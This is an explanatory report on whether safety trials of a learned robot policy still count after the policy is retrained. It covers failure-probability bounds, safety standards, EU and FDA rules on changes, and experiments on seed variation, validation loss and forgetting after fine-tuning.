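# Reusing statistical safety evidence across retrained versions of learned robot policies

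## What trials of a robot policy show, and why retraining puts them in question

A learned robot policy is a model that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions, and that was trained on data instead of written by hand as rules. Anyone who wants to deploy such a robot near people needs evidence that it will rarely hurt them. Much of that evidence comes from trials in which the robot performs tasks many times, and testers count how often something goes wrong and use statistics to draw conclusions about future use. But developers keep training their policies, and each round of training produces a policy that has not been through the trials. Someone must then decide how much the earlier trials still show about the new policy. Most of the theory comes from work on safety-critical software and autonomous vehicles, where engineers faced the same question.

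### Policies and their versions

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for household manipulation, defines a policy as a function from observations and instructions to a probability distribution over actions. The observations are typically camera images and the robot's joint positions. The robot samples an action from the distribution, carries it out, observes the result and repeats until the task ends. Because the actions are sampled, the same policy can behave differently when it faces the same scene twice.

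Policies of the same design differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish execution, during which new observations change the robot's next action but not its weights, from training, which changes the weights. They add that new weights need validation before release.

Today's large policies usually begin as vision-language models, which have learned from images and text. Developers then train them on robot demonstrations, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as images and text labelled with actions, often recorded while a person steers the robot remotely. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions. Developers later change the policy either by fine-tuning, which continues to train the existing weights on more data, perhaps a few dozen demonstrations of a new task, or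 by retraining, which starts again from an earlier set of weights or from scratch. Either way, the old version (A) and the new version (B) may share a name, an architecture and most of their training data, and still act differently in the same kitchen.

### Task success and safety failures

Robotics papers mostly report task success, the percentage of runs in which the robot finishes the job. Success is common, so a modest number of trials can give a rough estimate of its rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs each policy ten times per task and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. It takes roughly 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. This figure comes from the textbook formula for comparing two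 proportions.

A safety failure is different from a task failure. A robot that never lifts a cup has failed at its task without harming anyone, while a robot that knocks a pan of hot water off the stove as it delivers the cup has completed its task but had a safety failure. "Failure" here means a harmful event, such as a harmful contact or a dropped load, not an unfinished task.

Policies that succeed about equally often can differ in how safely they act. Among the fine-tuned policies that Peng and colleagues tested, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule on the way, for instance by toppling something. Two of the policies finished 32.0% and 31.8% of their tasks, but their violation rates were 23.8% and 17.5%. *HazardArena* (2026) reports a larger difference on a real arm between two policies fine-tuned from the same model, one on safe demonstrations only and the other with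 examples of refusal added. They completed harmless tasks at similar rates (46.0% and 47.4%). When the instruction was hazardous, such as mixing cleaning products, the first completed it in 39.6% of runs and the second in 0.4%.

A policy can also have a low violation rate because it does very little. The policies that Peng and colleagues tested without fine-tuning appeared about 80% safe but completed almost no tasks. At least half of that apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object.

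These benchmark violations are frequent partly because the designers built the tasks around hazards. Real use requires much lower failure rates. If a robot performs 200 tasks a day, a failure probability of 1% would mean two failures a day, and 1 in 10,000 would mean one about every fifty days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a failure does, but 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable requirement for a robot that carries loads past people.

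### From failure-free trials to a bound

The failure probability, p, is the chance of a failure on one task drawn at random from real use. Reliability engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. It is defined only for a given operational profile, which is the mix of tasks, places and people the robot meets and how often it meets each. Suppose 90% of a robot's trips run through empty aisles, where it fails once in 100,000 trips, and 10% run through crowded ones, where it fails once in 1,000. Then p = 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 10,000. If the crowded share rises to 20%, p nearly doubles, even though the policy is unchanged.

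Suppose the weights and the profile are fixed. For each trial, a tester draws a task according to the profile, sets up the scene, runs the robot and records whether a failure occurred. Each trial is then like a draw with replacement from an urn in which a fixed fraction p of the balls is black, where a black ball stands for a failure. Roboticists already treat task success this way. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for example, models every run as an independent Bernoulli trial (a trial with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability), and on real hardware an operator resets and randomises the scene before each run.

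Suppose that n trials pass without a failure. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean record would be an unlikely stroke of luck. The usual convention rejects every value of p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance, which puts the boundary at

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

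p ≈ 3/n.

Twenty failure-free trials are therefore consistent with a failure probability as high as 13.9% (by the exact formula), fifty with 5.8%, and three hundred with 1%. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials. With no failures, lowering the confidence to 90% replaces the 3 with 2.3, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 episodes for a bound of 5%.

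The 95% means that if p were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that p lies below the bound with probability 95%. To make that second claim, an assessor needs Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is a statement of what they believed about p before the trials began. The distinction matters more once an assessor wants to combine trials of one version with beliefs about how another compares.

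### Where testing alone runs out

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability claimed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at three billion failure-free runs for a failure probability of one in a billion.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic treatment of this difficulty. It considers targets such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment in civil aircraft. In its analysis, an observer who has no prior belief about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure should give probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to its surviving another t hours. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior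 beliefs would shorten the testing, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on those beliefs. To reach a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer must more or less believe in that figure before testing starts.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, found their basic message still valid. They also complained that readers had credited them with fixed numerical limits, such as 10⁻⁴, which they had never set. How much testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect. They observed that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible, but that doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up is trustworthy. That doubt is serious for robots because physics simulators reproduce contact only approximately, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang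 and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A claim of 1 in 10,000 per task is far less demanding than the aircraft figure. A determined developer can run 30,000 physical trials, but they are expensive, so the developer will be reluctant to discard the results.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials match the operational profile and are independent of one another, and if the system stays the same throughout the trials and the later use the claim covers.

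Whoever chooses the test cases must match them to the conditions the robot will meet in use. A tester who avoids the crowded aisles in the example above measures the failure probability of a robot that works only in empty aisles. Littlewood and Strigini warned that no method existed for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

Trials are not independent when failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a model with one extra parameter, λ, the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. For small p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is roughly (1 − (1 − λ)p)^n, and the bound loosens from 3/n to about 3/((1 − λ)n). Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 60,000 failure-free trials when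 λ is 0.5 and about 300,000 when λ is 0.9, instead of 30,000. When λ is 1, the whole series provides only as much evidence as a single trial.

The usual argument for treating demands as independent is that they are rare and that the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them. This argument suits an emergency shutdown system, but it is weaker for a robot that works a whole shift in one room, where a smeared lens or a worn gripper could affect a hundred tasks in a row. Resetting the scene before each trial helps, provided the reset removes whatever links the trials.

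### What retraining breaks

Retraining breaks the assumption that the system stays the same, though the trials may still be independent and match the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues apply the constant-probability model only to a "finalised" version in unchanging conditions, and they name a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component as a case in which the failure rate changes.

Let p_A be the failure probability of the old version, A, and p_B that of the new version, B. The chance that A completes n_A trials without failure is (1 − p_A)^n_A. This expression does not contain p_B, so the old trials alone rule out no value of p_B. They are still good evidence about A, and the old bound would apply again if the developer reinstalled A for the same use. A claim about B needs a further premise that links the two versions, such as that p_B is no higher than p_A, that B fails only on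 tasks where A also failed, or that the two probabilities lie within some stated distance of each other.

There are good reasons not to assume such a premise just because the developer meant the update as an improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a net gain can hide new failures on cases that the previous version solved. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three models on demonstrations that all obeyed the safety rules, the overall violation rate fell for one model and rose for the other two, largely because the fine-tuned robots handled objects more often and so had more chances to do damage. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited harm to its reliability, and that no convincing measure exists of how similar two programs are, so nobody can use similarity to determine how far experience with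 one should count for the other.

That leaves three possible answers, and a small example shows how they differ. Version A has passed 30,000 trials without a failure, and version B has passed 1,000 so far.

An assessor can discard the old trials, but the bound for B is then 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is thirty times weaker than the bound for A. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) says that the generally recommended statistical methods lead to this result because they treat any change to the system or its use as invalidating earlier evidence. Testing then starts from scratch after every update, which is expensive.

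An assessor can instead keep all the old trials, which gives a total of 31,000 and a bound slightly better than 1 in 10,000. This calculation still depends on an unstated linking premise, that p_B equals p_A.

Or an assessor can count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction were a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, B would have the equivalent of 4,000 trials and a bound of about 1 in 1,300. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, describe current practice with autonomous vehicles as often "all-or-nothing" and propose a partial method based on the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old. An assessor would have to justify the fraction, or whatever premise replaces it, with evidence about how A and B are related.

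## What rules require after a change, and what starting over costs

Standards and laws limit how much of the old evidence a developer may keep after retraining a policy. They were written mostly for conventional software, machines or medical devices, and only some of them are binding for robots.

### Standards for safety-critical systems

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant. Engineers who follow it may support a claim with a record of good past operation, called "proven in use" evidence. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts such a record only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use.

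Read literally, the condition rules out carrying over evidence from one version of a policy to another. Even a short fine-tuning run changes the weights, so version B is not the system that passed the old trials. The second half of the condition can exclude old trials even when the weights are unchanged, for instance after a robot moves from a quiet warehouse to a busy one.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products written mainly with self-driving vehicles in mind, works differently. A developer who follows it maintains a safety case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. After a change, the developer must find and repair the affected parts of the argument. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that both standards encourage the use of operational evidence. They also observe that principles such as "proven in use" allow an assessor to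 judge a changed system to be no worse than the old one, but give no rule for how much weight that judgement should carry alongside new tests.

Neither standard is a law. A robot maker has to follow them only where a contract, a regulator or another rule demands it.

### European machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will cover most robots sold in Europe, but not military machines or those built for temporary research use in laboratories. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to cecheck's online summary of the law, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and it does not define a substantial modification.

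The new Regulation does define a substantial modification. It is a physical or digital change, made after the machine has gone on the market or into service, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and so require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

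This definition fits retrained policies badly because it depends on the protective measures that a change calls for and sets no threshold for the failure probability. Suppose a warehouse operator fine-tunes an arm's policy on its own initiative, and the arm begins to swing out over the walkway. If the operator now has to add a light curtain and wire it into the safety control system, the modification is substantial. If the fine-tuning instead makes the arm drop loads three times as often, and no extra guard would help, the modification probably is not substantial.

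Updates that the manufacturer planned fall outside the definition, but the manufacturer must still keep machines in series production in line with the safety requirements as their design changes. It must also correct, withdraw or recall a machine that it has reason to believe does not comply. These duties cover a monthly policy update, but they do not specify how many new trials would show that the updated robot still complies.

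Anyone who makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. They must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the machine complies, and declare on their sole responsibility that it does. For some of the riskier categories, the assessment involves an outside body, while for unlisted machines the new manufacturer assesses its own work. Private individuals who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties at a lower threshold, as soon as they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A distributor who fine-tunes a policy for a customer could reach that threshold without making a substantial modification.

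The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with learning systems more directly. It requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider had already specified and documented at the first assessment. But this rule no longer applies directly to robots that count as machinery, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where only a few of the Act's articles apply.

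In their place, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43, which contains the exemption for changes fixed in advance, so robot makers cannot yet know whether a documented retraining plan will qualify for the same exemption.

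### Plans for change in medical devices

The most developed scheme for updating learned models comes from American medical-device law. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to make significant changes to a device without a new application if the changes follow a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain for devices that use AI, and the August 2025 edition has the same three.

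The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then writes a modification protocol that sets acceptance criteria in advance and covers how it will gather data and retrain, test and release each new version. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. Retraining on new data can qualify if the data come from the intended patients and from the same type and range of input signal. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites.

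If a retrained version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and will probably need a new application before releasing it. Such a departure can also violate the law on adulterated and misbranded devices.

The manufacturer avoids filing a new application but still has to produce the evidence it would have submitted with one. The only opening for reusing earlier evidence is in the protocol, which may test an update on only a subset of the original tests or against different criteria. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe and justify any such difference. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that a smaller test is enough, and the FDA judges that argument before anyone trains the new version. This timing is valuable because a developer with a new version waiting for release has a strong motive to find the old evidence sufficient.

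A manufacturer can obtain clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has been changed under a plan, the law also requires the manufacturer to compare against the version the FDA authorised before those changes. This limits how far a series of small updates can lower the standard. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

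These rules apply to a learned policy only if it is part of a medical device, such as a surgical robot. For a warehouse or kitchen robot they are only an analogy, and the analogy is weakest for testing. The FDA's example scenarios include software that analyses skin lesions and X-rays. A manufacturer can test every new version of such software on the same stored images, because the software's output doesn't change them. But a robot's actions affect what its cameras record next, so recordings of an old version cannot fully show what a new one would have done, and testers have to run the new version in a simulator or on hardware. A robot maker could still follow the rules' structure by writing down, before retraining, which data it will add, which tests the new version must pass and what result would stop the release.

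### What starting over costs

Suppose a company's 100 robots together complete 40,000 tasks a day, and the company wants to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n bound, it needs 30 million tasks without a failure, which takes 750 days. If one task fails, it needs about 47 million tasks, or nearly 1,190 days.

Now suppose that the company updates the policy every 30 days and that each update resets the count to zero. No version ever completes more than 1.2 million tasks. The best bound the company can reach, on the last day before the next update, is

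3 / (40,000 × 30) = 2.5 in a million.

This bound is 25 times weaker than the claim the company wants to make, and more years without failures do not improve it. In ten years the fleet would complete 146 million tasks, but even if none failed, the best bound would still be 2.5 in a million. To reach 1 in 10 million within a month, the company would need a million tasks a day, or 2,500 robots working at the same pace.

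Less demanding claims are much cheaper to re-establish:

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tasks needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 75 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 750 |

With monthly updates, the company can start over each time and still support a claim of 1 in 100,000 after about a week. To support a claim stronger than 2.5 in a million, it has to update less often, enlarge the fleet, or find a way to count some tasks from before the update.

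The table is optimistic because it assumes that the fleet completes the tasks without a failure, which is likely only if the policy is much better than claimed. A policy that fails on average once in 10 million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285 million.

The table also counts tasks in real use, when people are nearby and there is the least evidence about the new version. If an update had raised the failure probability to 1 in 10,000, the fleet would average four failures a day. The company could run the first 30,000 trials in a test hall instead, but at five minutes each, that would take 2,500 robot-hours per update.

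Resetting the count can discourage repairs. By day 700, the company has completed 28 million clean tasks and almost reached its target. If engineers then see a near miss that fine-tuning might prevent, the company would lose nearly two years of evidence by making the repair but none by leaving the fault alone. The European Union's transitional rule for high-risk AI creates a similar incentive for systems that the AI Act covers directly. If a model of system is on the market before the new requirements start, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. The provider must then meet all of the requirements, including conformity assessment.

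### Whether near-identical experience should count

Salako and colleagues think IEC 61508's condition could reasonably be called "too Draconian". They accept that a change breaks the direct statistical link to the old trials, but argue that the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. They grant that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare. The difficulty, they say, is quantifying how much relevance the record has lost. Wasting the old evidence concerns them most when the claim is very demanding, because direct evidence is scarcest then.

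Littlewood and Strigini's older warnings about bad fixes and unmeasurable similarity between versions favour the strict rule, which treats old trials as having no relevance to the new version. This is safe but discards information. Salako and colleagues, who include Strigini, agree that relevance is hard to quantify, but they would let the old trials count in part, as far as the assessor's confidence in the new version allows.

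How much comfort should anyone take from the fact that disastrous changes are rare? Suppose that 99 updates in 100 leave the failure probability at 1 in 10 million, and that one in 100 raises it to 1 in 10,000. The chance of a failure on the first task after an update is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.1 in a million.

That is eleven times the usual figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one update in a hundred that is bad. Even that rate of bad updates is too high for a claim this strong.

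But in the same example, the strict rule also discards useful evidence. If the new version completes 30,000 trials without a failure, which a bad version would do only 5% of the time, the chance that it is bad falls from 1% to about 0.05%. The chance of a failure on the next task falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. An assessor who had discarded the evidence from earlier versions could use the same trials to support only a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

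The example uses invented numbers and only two kinds of update. An update that raised the failure probability to 1 in a million would pass the 30,000 trials 97% of the time. So the argument for keeping old evidence depends on knowing something about how often updates go wrong, and how badly. Salako and colleagues suggest that an assessor look at how often fixes to comparable systems, under comparable approval processes, have reduced reliability.

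That record hardly exists for robot policies, and the little evidence available does not suggest that harmful updates are rare. Fine-tuning raised the violation rate of two of the three models that Peng and colleagues tested, but those models could do almost nothing beforehand, so the result may be weak evidence about routine updates to a working policy. Still, a developer who wants to rely on harmful updates being rare should have a release history that supports it.

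### Impact analysis and who decides

A developer can avoid both extremes by working out what a change affects and retesting only that, which engineers call impact analysis. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a graded version for robots. It starts from a written claim about a particular deployment. The claim lists the model version, the robot's body and tools, the tasks, the operating conditions, the supporting evidence and the changes that would require new validation. When something changes, the developer traces which parts of the claim depended on it.

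Minor changes may then need only targeted regression tests, which rerun selected cases to check that nothing has become worse. A change to the robot's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may require evaluating the whole system again. Under this scheme, an updated network driver might need tests of timing and of the emergency stop. A new gripper, a higher force limit or a move from a fenced cell to a shared aisle could need the full evaluation, even if the weights stayed the same. According to the paper, a better average benchmark score is not reason enough to deploy an update.

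Yang and colleagues attach this procedure to six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, where an organisation checks, as models and conditions change, whether the existing evidence still justifies what the robot is allowed to do. A robot can lose its level when evidence expires or its configuration changes. The scheme has no legal force, and they leave the numerical thresholds to standards for particular uses.

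They also leave open who should do the analysis. A warehouse robot's base model, fine-tuning, hardware and building may each be the responsibility of a different company. The base model's developer knows what changed in its training, while the warehouse operator knows how crowded the aisles are. Yang and colleagues list how to coordinate change control among such organisations as an open research problem. Existing law gives a partial answer. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer applies it. For machinery in Europe, the decision falls mostly to the manufacturer, or to whoever has become the manufacturer by modifying the machine.

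Fine-tuning is especially hard to classify. Yang and colleagues list it among the changes that need impact analysis, but they do not say whether it is minor or a change to core behaviour. In conventional software, an engineer can often see which functions call the one that changed and focus tests there. Fine-tuning can alter weights that the robot uses in every task, so a few dozen demonstrations of stacking plates might also change how it carries a kettle. An assessor has to compare how the two versions behave to tell which kind of change it is, because the update's purpose and the size of the new dataset do not settle this.

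## Finding out how far the new version has moved

A developer can compare two versions of a policy without running the robot by measuring how much the weights changed, listing the differences in training data, or checking how closely each version predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations. These checks take little effort, but each can show little change even when the robot behaves very differently.

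High agreement on single decisions doesn't show that two versions will perform alike on whole tasks, partly because a robot's actions affect its later observations, so one different choice can change the rest of a run. Suppose that versions A and B would choose differently at one decision in 100, and that a task takes 50 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. After the first disagreement, B is handling a scene that A might never have encountered. Some of those runs will still end well, because a policy can correct a small mistake.

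### Retraining with a different seed

The mildest kind of retraining changes only the seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Cowling (2026) measured its effect on a real robot in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*.

One operator guided a low-cost arm through 225 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling set 25 demonstrations aside and arranged the other 200 into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. Cowling then trained four kinds of policy on these sets. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned to act from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which build on vision-language models and had already been trained on data from other robots. Models trained with the same recipe on the same set differed only in their seed, which fixed the order of the samples, the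 random noise and, for ACT and Diffusion Policy, the initial weights. Each model had 30 seconds to attempt the task from each of the same ten ball placements.

The four SmolVLA models trained on all 200 demonstrations moved the arm from its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs. If all four had been equally likely to move it, differences this large would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. The models delivered the ball in 1, 3, 4 and 7 runs, respectively. Once the arm moved, they did about equally well.

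Each score comes from only ten runs, so it matters how much a score varies when nothing changes. In each of twelve comparisons, Cowling tested one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) twice on the same ten placements. The two scores differed by 2.0 successes on average, and 40 of the 120 placements changed outcome, compared with about 44 expected from chance alone. Two models therefore have to differ by about six successes in ten before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Cowling did not retest SmolVLA, but all of SmolVLA's runs took place on one day, so equipment changes between days cannot explain why its seeds differed.

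By contrast, ACT's four seeds and π0.5's three models (from two seeds) varied about as much as expected by chance. The one borderline case was ACT with 100 demonstrations, where the seeds scored 7, 10, 10 and 10, but one such result is unsurprising among Cowling's 20 comparisons. These policies may still have a seed effect, since four seeds with ten runs each can reveal only a large one.

Diffusion Policy's scores varied most, but some of that variation appeared without retraining. With 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 and the other scored 0, then 0 again on a retest. With 200, one seed scored 3, and the other scored 7 but only 2 when retested six days later. Anyone who had run only the first session would have attributed the gap between 3 and 7 to the seed.

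A much larger study in simulation found small seed effects. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies from two seeds for each of 25 combinations of model size and data size, and ran thousands of episodes per policy. The two seeds' success rates never differed by more than about four percentage points. However, each rate is an average over 23 kitchen tasks, so differences on individual tasks could cancel out.

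Nearly identical training data does not guarantee similar behavior either. Cowling's demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy models trained on them started moving in only 4 of 110 runs. After Cowling cut the pauses and retrained, the new models started moving in 135 of 150 runs. A model retrained on the uncut demonstrations and tested alongside the new models stayed still in 9 of 10 runs, so a change in the equipment is an unlikely cause. However, two other models retrained on the uncut demonstrations started moving in 12 of 20 runs, so the pauses may not fully explain the difference.

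### Why prediction error misses these differences

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored the same models on the 25 demonstrations set aside earlier. The main score, called action error, is the average gap between the joint positions that a policy predicts and those that the operator commanded:

action error = (1 / NHJ) × Σ |predicted − demonstrated|.

The sum runs over N recorded frames, the H actions the robot would carry out before its next observation, and the arm's J = 6 joints. On this measure, the SmolVLA seeds that started 2, 3, 6 and 10 times differed by about 1%.

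The recordings could not reveal the difference because the operator always moved in the end. Before the operator moved, the correct prediction was to stay still, so a policy that tended to stay still scored well there. On the real arm, staying still leaves the camera image unchanged, so the policy is likely to stay still again. SmolVLA makes this choice about 18 times in 30 seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has a 20% chance of starting to move each time and another has a 2% chance. The first would start in 98% of its runs and the second in about 30%, although they might differ on only a small share of the recorded frames.

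Action error also ranked the types of policy poorly. Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut demonstrations had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. That comparison is partly unfair, because the policies predict different distances ahead and errors grow with distance. But Cowling scored SmolVLA and π0.5 over the same 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were similar, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73% across all runs and 71% and 73% among runs in which the arm started. So action error indicated how well a policy handled the ball but not whether the arm would start.

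Developers more often look at validation loss, the training objective calculated on held-out data. For policies that generate actions by removing noise, such as Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this objective measures how well the network repairs a corrupted action at every noise level, not only how good the final action is. Cowling found that these policies' validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

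Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, compared scores such as validation loss with the results of 1,800 runs on a real robot arm. Validation loss ranked a diffusion policy's checkpoints roughly in reverse order of success but agreed moderately well with success for π0.5, so its usefulness seems to depend on the policy.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a similar rise in average prediction error can come with very different drops in success. They added noise to the actions of a policy that packs a box in simulation, either a little everywhere or more only at critical moments, such as when the robot lines up the lid. They matched the two so that each raised prediction error by about 2.5%. Success fell by 4 percentage points with the noise spread out and by 40 points with the noise concentrated. Success can fall even when error improves. In the *WorldToken* experiments, extending a policy's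 memory from five steps to ten lowered action error by 4–5% in both seeds, but success dropped by 1.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also make a policy lose the ability to do earlier tasks. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, trained π0.5 on ten simulated tasks until it succeeded 90.8% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on two new block-stacking tasks. Its success rate reached 93% on the new tasks but fell to 16.6% on the original ten.

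Results also varied widely across the ten tasks in that average. The success rate fell to zero on six of them, including opening a microwave (from 72%) and handing over a microphone (from 100%), while placing a plate still worked 60% of the time. A developer who tested only block stacking would have concluded that the update was successful.

Restricting which weights can change did not help much. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Garg and colleagues fine-tuned this way, success on the earlier tasks still fell to 28.0%.

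In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) found that fine-tuning a policy on new data alone made it worse at other tasks, while mixing in old training data, which is called replay, made it better at them. They started from a pretrained vision-language-action model that could attempt ten simulated tasks, and collected new demonstrations for five on which it did poorly. On the other five, success was 87.6% before fine-tuning, 56.4% after training on the new data alone, and 95.6% after training with replay. Each figure comes from 250 runs. The 56.4% is a favorable figure, because it comes from the best checkpoint of that training run and further training made things worse.

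Training on the new data alone also reduced success from 32.0% to 0.4% on the tasks it was supposed to improve. The new demonstrations began partway through a task, at moments when the policy was uncertain, so they may have taught it little about the earlier steps.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) appears to contradict these results. In its experiments, policies learned ten simulated tasks one after another, with a stored sample of data from earlier tasks replayed alongside each new one. When the sample held 20% of the old data, one pretrained model lost an average of 2.7 percentage points on earlier tasks and another gained 1.6, while small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

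But when the same pretrained models learned without any replay, they lost between 56 and 76 points. The 74-point loss that Garg and colleagues measured falls inside that range, so the results mostly agree. Pretraining makes replaying a small amount of old data much more effective, but it doesn't protect a policy that trains on new data alone. In the same paper, a few steps of further training could bring back skills that seemed lost. This helps a developer who notices the loss in time, but it doesn't protect people near a robot running the version that lost those skills.

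The replayed data must cover every task on which the developer wants to preserve performance. When Karli and Fitzgerald replayed old data only for the five tasks they were improving, the success rate on the other five was 83.6%, compared with 90.0% when they replayed data for all ten.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the original training data. Garg and colleagues tested a substitute: they had the old policy perform the old tasks, then trained on recordings of those runs. With ten recordings per task, the success rate on the old tasks was 70.6%, compared with 85.6% when they replayed the original demonstrations. This method can also reproduce the old policy's bad behavior, so on a real robot they discarded recordings with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a basket.

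Another option is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Karli and Fitzgerald cut it to a hundredth of its usual value or less. The policy kept its performance on old tasks (91.2%) but barely improved on the five weak ones, reaching 34.4% compared with 49.2% with replay. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and got almost the same result. Since they combined the penalty with the low learning rate, the penalty may have contributed little.

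### What task success implies about harmful failures

All these results measure how often the robot finished its task, not how often it did harm. A version that starts more reliably will finish more tasks, but it will also have more chances to do damage, like the policies that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned. So a change in the success rate doesn't show whether the failure probability rose or fell. It does show that the new version acts differently, which is reason enough not to assume that p_B equals p_A.

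An unchanged success rate is even weaker evidence. Suppose an update raises the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Karli and Fitzgerald ran 500 trials per checkpoint, and in that many trials the worse version would have a 61% chance of showing no failures. Its success rate would hardly change either, because a failure in one task out of 1,000 can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

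Replay has a similar weakness. The 2% sample in the experiments on pretrained models contained 100 recorded moments per task. If one recorded moment in 1,000 shows the robot stopping for a person's hand, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The policy could then still perform all its earlier tasks, even though the replayed data included no examples of stopping for a hand. None of these experiments tested whether a policy would lose such a behaviour, but a developer can avoid the risk by deliberately choosing safety-relevant moments to replay.

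### Comparing two versions in practice

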